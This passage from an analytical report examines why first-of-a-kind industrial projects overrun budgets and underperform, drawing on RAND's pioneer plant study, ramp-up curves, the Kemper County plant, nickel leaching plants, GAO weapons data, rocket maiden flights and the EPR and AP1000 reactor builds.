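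They suggest that the explanation is where in the plant a new step sits. Suppose a plant has ten steps in a row. If only the last one is new, engineers can estimate nearly all the flows from experience. If the first one is new, they have to guess what comes out of it, and that guess affects the size of everything downstream. A dryer that receives wetter material than expected will slow the whole line, even if it is a standard dryer working perfectly. In the full equation, going from no measured balances to a full set adds 33 points of capacity, as much as removing three or four new steps.

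This also partly explains why the solids plants did so badly. Their designers had taken only about a quarter of the balance equations from earlier plants, compared with nearly 70% for the other plants. The team strongly suspected that theory was much weaker for solids, which clog, wear away equipment and stick together in ways that are hard to calculate, and that engineers had trouble applying experience from one solids plant to another.

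The correlation does not prove that calculated balances caused the poor output. A plant with few measured balances has few similar predecessors, so its designers would have lacked other kinds of experience too. The calculations also date from the 1960s and 1970s, and a later section discusses how much better modern simulation can do. But a causal link is plausible, because an error in the calculated flows can lead designers to choose the wrong size of vessel.

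RAND counted a process step as new unless someone had used it commercially, even if it had worked in a pilot plant. Merrow and colleagues concluded that a demonstration plant helps the first commercial plant only if it is large enough to use commercial-size equipment. They found no consistent relationship between firms' pilot plants and project outcomes, but this part of the analysis was weak because data were missing.

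### How far to trust the equations

RAND's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) later gave instructions for applying both equations. The original researchers had been more cautious, advising companies to fit similar equations to their own past projects because no one could be sure that the 40 or so plants were typical. They also warned that some firms had already begun to raise their estimates in response to the research, and that applying the equation to those estimates would count the same problem twice.

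The cost equation also calls for caution because its 106 estimates come from only 40 plants. The team chose its handful of variables from a much longer list and measured the equations' accuracy on the same plants it had used to fit them. An equation that fits its own sample to within ten points will usually do worse on the next plant. Engineers also rated the impurity and waste problems after their plants were built, when they knew how the projects had gone.

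The sample was also not random. Firms chose which plants to offer, though RAND asked them not to pick plants just because they had gone badly. RAND sought plants that were larger and more innovative than average, and a high share that handled solids. The sample includes only finished plants, so it leaves out projects that owners cancelled because of trouble.

In several cases, managers had rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators had lowered it by cutting the contingency and making more optimistic assumptions. These reduced estimates were usually even further from the final cost than the originals. RAND left them out, which matters for the argument about honesty because its equation therefore describes the errors that remain when nobody has ordered a lower number.

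None of this casts doubt on the main pattern, because the gaps between 94% and 66%, and between 84% and 49%, are differences between simple averages and do not depend on the regression. The exact coefficients are much less certain.

### Ramp-up curves

Mining engineers have also collected evidence on how quickly new plants reach full output. Hatch's *Part 3 The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2026) defines ramp-up as the climb from start-up to steady operation at design capacity.

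In 1998 the metallurgist Terry McNulty collected the histories of 41 metallurgical and chemical plants and plotted each one's output, as a share of design capacity, against time since commissioning. McNulty sorted the plants into four groups, each with a typical curve, from Series 1, which reached capacity quickly, to Series 4, which fell far short. McNulty also listed what the plants in each group had in common. Hatch, an engineering firm that sells commissioning services, gives the lists roughly as follows.

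| Curve | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Series 1 | Mature technology, detailed pilot tests, experienced supervisors, technical support during ramp-up |
| Series 2 | At least one of: an early licence for the process, prototype equipment, incomplete pilot tests or unrepresentative samples, severe heat, pressure or corrosion, careless design of simple tasks such as moving material |
| Series 3 | Series 2 features, plus some of: very limited pilot tests, poorly understood raw material, neglect of product quality, serious design flaws, a rushed schedule |
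| Series 4 | Series 2 and 3 features, plus others such as: prototype equipment in two or more critical steps, smaller equipment or less cautious design rules, chemistry that nobody understands |

By 2014 the collection had grown to 81 plants, and McNulty added a faster curve, Series 1A, based on the best 23. Of the roughly 140 plants now in the collection, about half, including some that used new technology, followed Series 1. The rest failed to reach design capacity within a reasonable time. RAND's plants split in about the same way, although the two studies measured success differently. In 2026, MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty reported in *McNulty Curves* that nearly three decades of added cases had not changed the explanations for success, which were good information before design, well-developed design criteria, an experienced and committed owner, and no rushed schedule.

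The curves depend on hindsight more than they appear to. McNulty grouped plants by their results and then looked for shared features, and a few of those features, such as "significant design flaws", are much easier to spot after a plant has failed. An owner can honestly believe that a project belongs in Series 1 until it starts up. The lists are more useful for items that anyone can check beforehand, such as whether the pilot tests covered every important step and used samples of the real ore.

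### Kemper County

Most of the fuel plants that RAND's sponsors had in mind were never built, but three decades later Mississippi Power, part of Southern Company, tried something similar. It set out to build a 582-megawatt power station in Kemper County, Mississippi, that would run on lignite, a low-grade coal. Two gasifiers would turn the lignite into a fuel gas called syngas, and equipment would remove much of the carbon dioxide before turbines burned the gas. Southern Company had developed the gasifier at a test facility with the engineering firm KBR and the US government, according to the Department of Energy's *Southern Company* page. In RAND's terms, Kemper was a plant that processed solids and had several new steps.

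The 2010 estimate was $2.97 billion. By June 2017 it had risen to about $7.38 billion after government grants (Southern Company, *Contingencies and Regulatory Matters*, 2017), an overrun of 148% without adjusting for inflation.

The power station opened in two parts. The ordinary part, turbines that can also burn natural gas, entered service in August 2014, three months after the date planned for the whole plant, and also exceeded its cost estimate. The gasifiers first made syngas in July and September 2016, but did not both run together with the turbines until January 2017. Mississippi Power could not keep them running steadily. In May 2017 it found that the syngas coolers, a critical component, would need replacing earlier than planned, at significant cost and after a long wait for parts. The Department of Energy's environmental impact statement, *Kemper County IGCC EIS*, had given a target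 of at least 80% availability for the gasifiers, without a spare gasifier.

According to E&E News' *Southern Co. suspends $7.5B next-generation plant*, the overruns at Kemper came mostly from joining the plant's 16 parts together, which took far more piping, wiring and labour than planned. The big new components (the gasifier, steam system and turbine) all came in close to their expected cost. RAND had expected to find this kind of integration problem, but in its sample, linking proven steps in new ways did not help explain poor output. At Kemper, though, some of the steps were new, so the designers did not have settled figures for the flows that the pipes had to carry.

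The gasifiers did not fail outright, but the plant's economics had worsened during construction. Forecasts of long-term natural gas prices had fallen a lot, so a station running on gas looked much cheaper than one running on lignite. Expected running costs had also risen by an average of $105 million a year. In June 2017 the state regulator announced that it wanted customers to bear none of the risk of the gasifiers, and Mississippi Power suspended work on them a week later. By the end of September the company had written off about $5.9 billion before tax. Had gas stayed expensive, it might have paid for new coolers and eventually got the gasifiers to work. Shareholders sued, alleging that executives had misled them about the cost and schedule, which Southern Company denied.

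### Nickel by acid

High-pressure acid leaching extracts nickel from some ores by mixing them with acid in a hot, pressurised vessel called an autoclave. A plant at Moa Bay in Cuba has used the method since the early 1960s, and for more than 30 years it was the only one. In late 1998 and early 1999, three companies in Western Australia started up plants called Murrin Murrin, Cawse and Bulong. The owners of Murrin Murrin and Cawse had rushed their projects to take advantage of high metal prices.

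Unlike Moa Bay, the Australian plants used horizontal autoclaves lined with titanium. This arrangement saved energy but went beyond anything engineers had built. Miller writes in *Benchmarking the HPAL Process* that many of the project teams failed to see that their pilot tests "had demonstrated the chemistry of the process, but not the engineering of the plant". The plants were in effect large prototypes, and faults in the new engineering, along with ordinary equipment problems, caused expensive delays. Murrin Murrin took a long time to reach capacity and the other two closed, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Murrin Murrin nickel operation*. Miller adds that many of the industry's problems had nothing to do with the leaching itself, and that some parts of the new design worked well but got little credit.

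These plants would have looked fairly safe if judged only on whether the chemistry was proven. Their builders had a working plant to look at, more than three decades of operating history and successful pilot tests. But they had no record of that chemistry running in equipment of that type and size. RAND's definition of a new step depends on this distinction.

Later builders tried to learn from these troubles. *Management of Technical Risk for the Ravensthorpe Nickel Project* (2004) describes how the planners of another Australian plant responded. But the industry learned slowly and unevenly. The Goro plant in New Caledonia, which began production in 2011, cost nearly $6 billion against an initial estimate of $1.4 billion, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Goro nickel operation*.

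The newest plants, in Indonesia, cost about $30,000–35,000 for each tonne of nickel they can make in a year, against close to $100,000 for the earlier generation, according to The Assay's *The Rise and Rise of Indonesian HPAL*. Wood Mackenzie reports that they also went from feasibility study to commissioning in record time. Practice should bring such improvements, but the Indonesian plants also benefited from a different country, different contractors and different ore, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice.

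## Is novelty itself to blame for overruns?

In RAND's sample of process plants, those with more new technology ran further over budget and produced less. Studies of reactors and IT projects seem to contradict this, while data on American weapons and rockets support it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as new and what they measured.

### First reactors and later ones

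Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecasting*, a set of slides by the consultancy behind the Swiss waste-store forecast, compares first-of-a-kind reactors with later ones, using the firm's records of 202 nuclear construction projects. The firm found no significant difference in cost overrun, but the first-of-a-kind reactors kept significantly closer to their schedules (p = 0.011).

However, the firm had cost data for only seven first-of-a-kind reactors and schedule data for only five, which it warns is too few for reliable estimates. Its figures for the three main reactor types show how widely nuclear overruns vary. Pressurised water reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, boiling water reactors send steam from the core straight to the turbine, and pressurised heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen.

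| Reactor type | Mean cost overrun | Median cost overrun | Cases | Mean schedule overrun | Median schedule overrun | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 95% | 47% | 128 | 61% | 40% | 121 |
| Boiling water | 179% | 119% | 46 | 63% | 40% | 46 |
| Pressurised heavy-water | 160% | 115% | 19 | 125% | 142% | 11 |

The average boiling water reactor overran its budget by nearly twice as much as the average pressurised water reactor, yet the firm found no statistically significant difference between them, even with 46 and 128 cases. A comparison with only seven cases on one side could miss a much larger gap. If the typical first reactor overran by 150% and the typical later one by 67%, the median in the Swiss study, a comparison of seven first reactors with about 190 others would detect the difference only about one time in three. This assumes that costs varied as much as they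 did in that study.

The schedule result may reflect the reactors' age more than their novelty. Oxford Global Projects also found that schedules slipped least for reactors opened in the 1970s or earlier, more for those opened in the 1980s, and most for later ones. The first reactor of a design opens before its copies, so the five first reactors are probably older than average. The slides also include well over a dozen comparisons, a few of which would look significant by chance.

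The firm does not define "first-of-a-kind" or name the seven reactors. It put nearly all of the 202 projects in the other group, so that group probably includes many reactors that were the first in their country or for their owner.

### Projects that managers call unique

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, studied how new a project seems to the people running it. Of the 365 organisations they asked for data on finished IT projects, 34 agreed. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 projects, asking them to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

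Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the perceived uniqueness scale was associated with 4.9 percentage points more cost overrun (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). The fitted line runs from about 6% under budget at a rating of 1 to about 38% over budget at a rating of 10. Over the same range, the estimated chance of a cost overrun of 76% or more rose from 1% to 37%. Perceived uniqueness was not significantly associated with schedule overruns, but only 108 projects had the data to test this.

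The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more, and found one for every project, in the same organisation or the same industry. Five of the 59 were meant to help banks comply with new regulations, and each of those banks had done similar work before. A manager in the Czech Republic gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse software package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) concluded that few projects, if any, are unique. They argue that projects suffer when managers think otherwise, because those managers do not look for lessons elsewhere.

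This is good advice for the Czech manager, but it does not show how real novelty affects overruns. If none of the 59 projects was really new, the study had no new projects to compare with familiar ones.

The direction of cause is also unclear. The researchers interviewed managers after their projects had finished, and a manager whose project went badly has a reason to remember it as exceptional. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that they cannot statistically rule this out, although they think it unlikely. The 2025 article makes the stronger claim that "from a statistical perspective" the bias caused the overruns.

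Some of the managers may also have been right that their projects were harder than usual. Uniqueness ratings were higher for projects with complex processing, many unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. The researchers report that none of these features helped predict extreme overruns once their model included perceived uniqueness. But only 16% of the projects, about 27, had extreme overruns, too few to separate causes that tend to occur together.

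Their test for a precedent was also loose, since it required only an earlier or simultaneous project of similar scope. The Australian nickel plants would have passed it because Moa Bay came before them, even though their equipment was untried.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues write that a project with no earlier experience to learn from would probably go very wrong. They also describe with approval a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations when hardly anyone had done such work. Consultants had estimated a lower cost risk than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this absurd and used the transport figures as a minimum instead. Using them as a minimum makes sense only if unfamiliar work is riskier than familiar work.

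### Weapons that started with unproven technology

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has measured the newness of technology directly. In its annual reviews of weapons programmes, it checks whether each critical technology was mature when full development began. GAO counts a technology as mature if a prototype has worked in a realistic environment, which is level 7 on a nine-level scale that NASA invented.

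GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) compared programmes that met this standard at the start with those that did not. It measured cost growth from the first full estimate, in constant prices.

| Change since the first full estimate | Mature technology at start | Immature technology at start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
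| Cost per unit, weighted by programme size | under +1% | +30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |

The differences are large, except in the simple average of cost per unit. But only about six (16%) of the 37 programmes for which GAO had data on starting maturity began with all their technology mature. The programme offices rated their own technology, and GAO checked few of the ratings. Most of the programmes were unfinished, so the table compares early estimates with newer ones, not with final costs.

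The Aerial Common Sensor, a spy plane for the US Army, started development in July 2004 with one of its six critical technologies mature. Five months later the contractor told the Army that the equipment was too heavy for the aircraft, and in January 2006 the Army cancelled the contract. The direct problem was weight, which more design work before development began might have revealed.

Later GAO figures also suggest that unfinished design matters as well as new technology. In an exploratory analysis of 17 programmes, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) found that three practices were associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth: starting with technology close to its final form, holding a preliminary design review before development, and releasing at least 90% of the drawings by the main design review. In 2020 GAO reported that cost per unit fell by 13.1% in programmes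 that held the early review and rose by 33.6% in those that did not. It fell by 5.5% in programmes that released the drawings in time and rose by 45.1% in those that did not.

These practices resemble RAND's project definition. They make the effect of new technology harder to isolate, since a design may be unfinished because its technology is new. A programme manager who waits for mature technology may also be more careful in other ways, or may have an easier job.

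The Pentagon still often starts programmes with unproven technology. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology, although the scheme aims to finish programmes within five years. Seven of eight programmes now in the scheme still had immature technology.

### First flights of rockets

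Engineers have built many more new types of rocket than of reactor, and it is usually obvious whether a launch succeeded. Launch records cover failures rather than overruns, but they allow a comparison of the same rocket design when it is new and after repeated launches.

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first two flights of new American launchers from 1980 to 2017, including only developers with at least five earlier successes. They treated a model as new if it had a significant change, such as a different engine. Of the 151 flights, 15 failed.

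Stricter definitions of "new" give much higher failure rates. After SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its debut in 2006, the online magazine The Space Review counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each launcher family. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) put the loss rate for the maiden flights of brand-new launchers since 1990 at 50%, but found a better record since 2000. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, reports that seven of 11 small launchers succeeded on their first flight. For comparison, Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counts eight failures among all 259 orbital attempts in 2024.

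| Source | Flights counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seradata | Maiden flights of brand-new launchers, 1990–2013 | 50% |
| The Space Review | First orbital attempt of each launcher family | 44%, plus two partial successes |
| Aerospace Corporation | First flights of small launchers | 36% |
| Cross and Vesely | First two flights of new or modified American launchers from experienced developers | 10% |
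| Slingshot Aerospace | All orbital attempts in 2024 | 3% |

Failures become rarer as the rockets become more familiar, but other things besides the technology also change from row to row. Many brand-new rockets come from new companies, and Cross and Vesely left out developers without a track record. The Space Review's count goes back to Sputnik, and according to a later article in the same publication, those early flights are a poor guide to modern ones because hardly anyone knew how to build a launcher then. Launchers that fail early are also more likely to be abandoned, which makes the surviving designs look better on their later flights.

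Cross and Vesely explain that standard risk models tend to miss the extra danger in early flights because they describe a mature rocket, after flights have exposed many of its design and assembly faults. They say the risk on a first flight can be ten times higher. Their own method estimates a failure risk of about 1 in 7 for the first flight of a hypothetical two-stage launcher with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel boosters. The estimate falls to 1 in 14 after one successful flight and 1 in 75 after ten. These later figures show how fast confidence should grow if every flight succeeds.

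### Why the results differ

The best explanation for the reactor result is its small sample. Seven cases are too few to contradict the larger body of evidence from process plants, weapons and rockets, which also has weaknesses but is mostly consistent.

Classing a whole project as "new" is also crude, because most new projects consist largely of familiar parts. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, NASA's leaders insisted during the Apollo programme that the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing already existed from earlier spaceflights. The Space Review noted that more than a third of the rockets on one list had parts and teams with earlier flight experience. When Cross and Vesely treated the imaginary launcher's boosters, upper-stage engines and some of its steering equipment as already proven, its first-flight risk fell from 13% to 9%. Most of the remaining risk came from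 the new first-stage engines, the separation systems and the electronics.

A system built from proven parts can still be unreliable. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier for the US Marines, had mature technology and a stable design, but GAO reports that tests before production revealed reliability failures, and the programme had to change the design. Classifying an entire project as "first" or "later" does not reveal such problems.

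The comparison of reactors has another problem, because a later reactor may have a new crew, a new supply chain or new safety rules, as Hinkley Point C did. Later American reactors often cost more than earlier ones. Reactors with such changes share some of the problems of a first build, so including them in the "later" group makes the two groups look more alike. Rockets give a cleaner comparison, since the same factory usually builds the next copy soon afterwards.

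An overrun also depends on the budget, and a sponsor who knows that a project is new can ask for more money. Raising estimates to reflect the unknowns is one of three options GAO lists for Congress and the Pentagon. The others are to accept the present results or to prove the technology before approving a programme.

Suppose a utility budgets $7.5 billion for its first reactor of a new design, including a generous allowance for surprises, and spends $9 billion. Expecting large savings on the second, it budgets $5.5 billion but spends $7.5 billion. The overrun rises from 20% to 36%, although the second reactor cost $1.5 billion less. Researchers comparing overruns would conclude that the first build went better, but comparing absolute costs would lead them to conclude that practice helped. There is no direct evidence that the seven reactors in the Oxford data had padded budgets, but the data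 could not reveal padding if it existed.

Familiar projects overrun too, so novelty can explain only part of the problem. RAND's cost equation gives a rough idea of how large that part is. It predicts an overrun of 101% for the early estimate of the jet-fuel plant in the previous section. If all the plant's technology had already been in commercial use, with everything else the same, the prediction would have been 27%. That is close to the 28% average overrun for transport projects, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

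## Why did the first EPR and AP1000 reactors cost so much more than planned?

Utilities began building four EPRs and eight AP1000s between 2005 and 2013, after a long lull in Western reactor construction. Ten opened years late, and the owners abandoned the other two.

French and German engineers based the EPR on the latest reactors in their own countries, the N4 and the Konvoi. They wanted to cut the chance of a major accident tenfold while producing more power. They added a metal lining to the reactor's double containment wall, made its outer layer much stronger, doubled the number of independent safety systems from two to four, and put in a "core catcher" to hold the fuel if it melted. An EPR needs about 400,000 tonnes of concrete, 1.8 times as much as an N4.

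In 2019 EDF's chief executive asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong at Flamanville. Folz read EDF's internal documents and interviewed about 70 people. In *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), he judged the core catcher to be the only real innovation. German plants already used the other main features that were new to EDF and the French regulator.

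The American company Westinghouse tried to make the AP1000 simpler than earlier reactors. In an accident, gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas would cool the core without outside power, so the plant needs fewer pumps, pipes and diesel generators. Much of the rest of the design came from reactors with decades of operating experience. Factories were to make hundreds of large modules, which cranes would lower into place. A 2006 paper gave 42 months as the expected construction time.

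### Plans and results

The EPR figures below come mainly from Folz and from *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by France's state audit office, the Cour des comptes. The AP1000 figures come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, a study led by Idaho National Laboratory. Construction time runs from first concrete to commercial operation, except for Flamanville, where it ends at grid connection. Olkiluoto's final cost is the unaudited figure that news reports usually give.

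| Project | Planned opening | Actual opening | Years to build (planned; actual) | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | 2009 | April 2023 | 4; 17.5 | €3bn | About €11bn |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | June 2012 | December 2024 | 4.5; 17 | €3.3bn | €23.7bn, with interest |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China (EPR) | 2014 | December 2018, September 2019 | 4.3; 9.2 and 9.4 | CNY 50bn | About CNY 95bn |
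| Sanmen 1 and 2, China (AP1000) | 2014, 2015 | September and November 2018 | 4.5; 9.4 and 8.9 | CNY 32.4bn | CNY 50bn |
| Haiyang 1 and 2, China (AP1000) | 2014–15, 2015–16 | October 2018, January 2019 | 5; 9.1 and 8.6 | Not published | Not published |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, US (AP1000) | 2016–17 | July 2023, April 2024 | 4; 10.3 and 10.4 | $14bn | About $35bn |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, US (AP1000) | 2017–18 | Abandoned August 2017 | – | $9.8bn | Over $9bn spent |

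The two cost columns do not always count the same things. Flamanville appears to have cost seven times its budget partly because EDF's €3.3 billion left out interest, the first load of fuel and the operator's own costs before opening. EDF's last comparable figure in Folz's report was €12.4 billion in 2015 euros, a little under four times the original. The French auditors report a 60% overrun at Taishan because they count the 20% margin that came with the budget, while the figures in the table give 90%. Vogtle's overrun is 150% in prices from different years and about 128% after adjusting for inflation. The Idaho study puts Vogtle's overnight cost at about $11,000 per kilowatt, or about $24 billion for the two units, so the $35 billion probably includes a lot of interest.

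Comparing countries helps separate the effects of a new design from those of inexperienced builders. China had been building reactors steadily, usually in under six years each, yet the first EPRs and AP1000s there took about nine. Experienced crews and suppliers were evidently not enough to build these designs on time, though some of the extra time came from safety reviews after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The European EPRs took about eight years longer than the Chinese ones despite their similar designs, so most of that gap must have come from how and where companies built them.

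### A budget that ignored EDF's own record

EDF estimated the cost of Flamanville in 2003 by scaling up from the earlier N4 design. It assumed that it would build two reactors, as part of a series of six, on a new riverside site. It then built only one, on a cramped site between a cliff and two working reactors. Market prices also encouraged optimism, since Areva and Siemens had offered Finland an EPR for €3 billion and Westinghouse had quoted about the same for its own design.

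The schedule was even less realistic. EDF promised 54 months from first concrete to commercial operation, but the first N4 had taken 142 months just to reach fuel loading, and the last had taken 98. Folz called the estimates "at best, unrealistic". A forecast based on EDF's last few reactors would have been much closer, although even 142 months is nearly 12 years, and Flamanville took 17.

EDF later broke down the overrun by cause, using its 2015 estimate of about €10.5 billion. The last column below combines the two parts of the budget, weighted by size, and ignores small differences in price years.

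| Cause | Contracts (€2.8bn to €8.35bn) | Engineering (€0.5bn to €2.15bn) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More materials or work than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| Regulations unknown at the start | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% | 31% |

Folz warned that the split was imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. EDF made the split itself and had some reason to blame regulators, which makes the small share for regulation more convincing. The first row alone comes to about €2.3 billion, or 70% of the original budget, so the plant would have cost far more than EDF had announced even without mishaps or delays. This row includes items missing from the first contracts, such as the core catcher, the most distinctive part of the design.

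### Building before the design was finished

When EDF approved Flamanville in 2006, engineers had finished the basic design but barely begun the detailed design. The project's managers expected to complete 40% of the engineering, or 2 million of an estimated 5 million hours, by the first concrete in late 2007. The engineering eventually took more than 20 million hours.

Crews therefore built parts of the plant while engineers were still designing others. A late decision about a pipe could mean moving a support or cutting into a finished wall. Flamanville had about 4,500 design changes, which engineers had to reconcile in eight successive versions of the whole plant's design. Folz thought a well-prepared project should have needed at most three.

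In the late 1990s, engineers shrank the buildings to cut the cost of the basic design. This made them harder to build, because the concrete walls were misaligned and there was little space for installing pipes and cables.

The AP1000 projects in the United States had the same problem under a stricter licensing system. Older American plants needed one approval to build and another to operate. Vogtle and V.C. Summer used a newer procedure that combined the two. This was supposed to save time, but it assumed a finished design. If the builder wanted to depart from the licensed design, the owner had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an amendment.

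The Idaho team counted 187 such requests between 2012 and 2022, a period that covers nearly all of Vogtle's construction. Some were probably minor, so the count does not show how much delay they caused. The builders also issued thousands of notices of changes in the field, many of which required new analysis and rework. The engineering firm Bechtel audited V.C. Summer and concluded that "the issued design is often not constructible". It also found that the project's master schedule lacked detail.

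### Late modules and bad welds

Modular construction lets a factory make one part of a plant while crews on site prepare another. It tends to raise the price of components but saves money by shortening construction. If the modules are late or defective, the owner pays the higher price without getting the shorter schedule.

NRC inspectors found an inadequate quality-assurance programme at a factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that made structural modules for the American AP1000s. The remedial work used up part of the time that modules were meant to save. Late deliveries were also hard to work around. Cranes lowered the modules, including a structure around the steam generators that weighed more than 1,000 tonnes, through the open top of the building in a strict order, so a missing module could hold up the ones after it.

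Defects in concrete and welding caused much of the rework at Flamanville. Workers left out some of the steel reinforcement in the base slab, and inspectors noticed late. Brackets for the large crane inside the reactor building had passed inspection with many faulty welds, and replacing them with a new design delayed the project by more than a year.

Welds on the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building caused more trouble. The plant's safety case assumed that these pipes could not break, so the welds had to be of especially high quality. In 2017 EDF announced that welds made between 2013 and 2016 did not meet this standard. Eight of them, where the pipes pass through the containment wall, were very hard to reach. EDF first proposed to justify leaving these eight as they were, then to repair them after start-up, but the French nuclear regulator rejected both proposals. In a 2019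 statement, *Flamanville EPR*, EDF said it preferred to repair them with remotely operated robots. By then it had put off loading fuel until late 2022.

Manufacturing and regulatory problems can make each other worse, as they did with the reactor vessel lid at Flamanville. Areva, the French company that supplied the reactor, had the steel dome for the lid forged in 2006. France had just tightened its rules for nuclear pressure equipment, and Areva chose to follow the new rules early, although it did not have to until 2011. Areva and the regulator did not agree until 2011 on how to test a 100-tonne piece of steel without destroying it. Meanwhile, Areva went on making the lid and, in 2010, found defects in 80% of the welds on the lid's fittings. Repairs lasted until 2015.

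In late 2014, the agreed tests on a similar dome showed that parts of the steel contained too much carbon, which can make it less tough. The vessel was already inside the reactor building. Areva made about 1,700 tests and measurements on three spare domes, and in 2017 the regulator accepted the lid for use until 2024. The regulator set that limit when the reactor was expected to open in 2019. According to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026), EDF planned to shut the reactor for nearly a year from late September 2026 for its first full inspection and a new lid.

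The rules and the manufacturer both seem partly to blame. Tests under the old rules might have missed the carbon, but settling the test method before making the lid would have avoided years of work on a part the regulator might not accept.

### Lost skills and quarrelling contractors

France began building its last N4 reactor in 1991, 16 years before it started on the Flamanville EPR. No European country ordered a reactor between 1991 and Finland's order in 2003. Folz found that most of the companies involved had lost skills, even though EDF had kept its existing plants running throughout.

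The Idaho researchers separate Vogtle's "first-of-a-kind" problems, such as the unfinished design, from "first-in-a-long-time" problems, such as shortages of skilled workers and the need to start up or convert factories. In 2020–21, crews at Vogtle spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work that was planned to take one hour, according to figures that Forsyth and colleagues cite.

EDF also managed Flamanville badly. The project had no full-time director until 2015. Its managers shared no schedule with the contractors. According to Folz, they long denied the delays and then tried to minimise each one. Many contracts had fixed prices based on quantities that EDF had scaled up from the N4. In one of them, the length of piping later rose by 140%. EDF and its contractors renegotiated some contracts as many as ten times.

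EDF was also slow to learn from Olkiluoto, although construction of the Finnish reactor had started more than two years earlier. Engineers from Areva and EDF worked on both plants through a joint company, which was supposed to pass lessons from one to the other. But Areva was competing with EDF for export orders, and moved many of its engineers to Finland. Folz found that Flamanville benefited little from the arrangement.

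Fixed prices did not protect the American owners for long. Westinghouse had agreed to absorb overruns at V.C. Summer, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2017, which cancelled the contract. The owners faced a bill of up to $24 billion and abandoned the project. Vogtle's owners continued with Bechtel as the new contractor and $3.7 billion from Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company. Areva, which had promised Finland a complete plant at a fixed price, also came close to bankruptcy.

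### Paying interest on an unfinished plant

During a delay, the project keeps paying for supervisors, security staff and rented cranes, and interest builds up. By the rule of thumb in the first section, interest at 6% adds about 14% to the cost of a plant that takes 4.5 years to build and about 51% to one that takes 17.

For Flamanville, that would mean about €6 billion of interest on €12.4 billion of construction costs. Nuclear Engineering International gives the state auditors' total as €20.4 billion, also in 2015 prices. The interest estimate is rough, since EDF did not spend the money evenly and costs rose again after 2019, but interest probably explains most of the difference between the two totals. The auditors calculated that the plant would earn less than EDF's average cost of capital.

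### Surprises at start-up

Some problems appeared only when engineers ran the equipment. The four large pumps that push water through each AP1000 reactor needed extensive redesign and retesting during the Chinese projects, which added to the delays. At Olkiluoto, tests of the heated plant in 2018 showed excessive vibration in a pipe connecting the main cooling circuit to the pressuriser, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure. The owner had dampers fitted. Part of a pressuriser valve there also broke because of stress corrosion, a kind of cracking that occurs only when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment.

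The worst unexpected problem was at Taishan, the first EPR to run, where some of the grids that hold the fuel rods in place wore down badly. Taishan's first reactor did not run satisfactorily for three years, and its owner underused it until the end of 2023. The French auditors write that the cause may be a design fault in the bottom of the reactor vessel, which would affect other EPRs too, and they cite similar evidence from Olkiluoto. EPRs also had unexpected fluctuations in the core's neutrons and faster corrosion than expected in the metal tubes around the fuel.

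Later EPR projects could use this experience. EDF's own safety inspector said Flamanville's preparations for start-up had benefited greatly from Taishan and Olkiluoto. But confidentiality clauses kept France's nuclear safety institute from seeing some of the raw data, and EDF found it hard to get information about Taishan even though it owns part of the plant.

The AP1000 did better once it was running. According to the Idaho study, the units ran about as much of the time in their first years as the most reliable light-water reactors. This is a point in the design's favour, because RAND's pioneer process plants typically ran well below capacity. It also fits Westinghouse's decision to use much of the same main equipment as plants that had run for decades.

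### Do later copies cost less?

Planners usually assume that they do. One common guideline for advanced reactors expects costs to fall by 6% each time the total capacity built of a design doubles, once the industry has built 8 gigawatts of it. Researchers call this percentage the learning rate. If C is the cost of a plant and x is the total built so far,

C is proportional to x^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b)

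*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% for 107 American reactors. The negative rate means that costs rose with experience, and each doubling of total capacity went with an overnight cost 2.15 times as high. At the guideline's 6% learning rate, three doublings would cut the cost by about 17%, but at −115% they would multiply it by about ten.

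That average mixes different designs, so the researchers also looked separately at the four standard American designs with more than 8 gigawatts built. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

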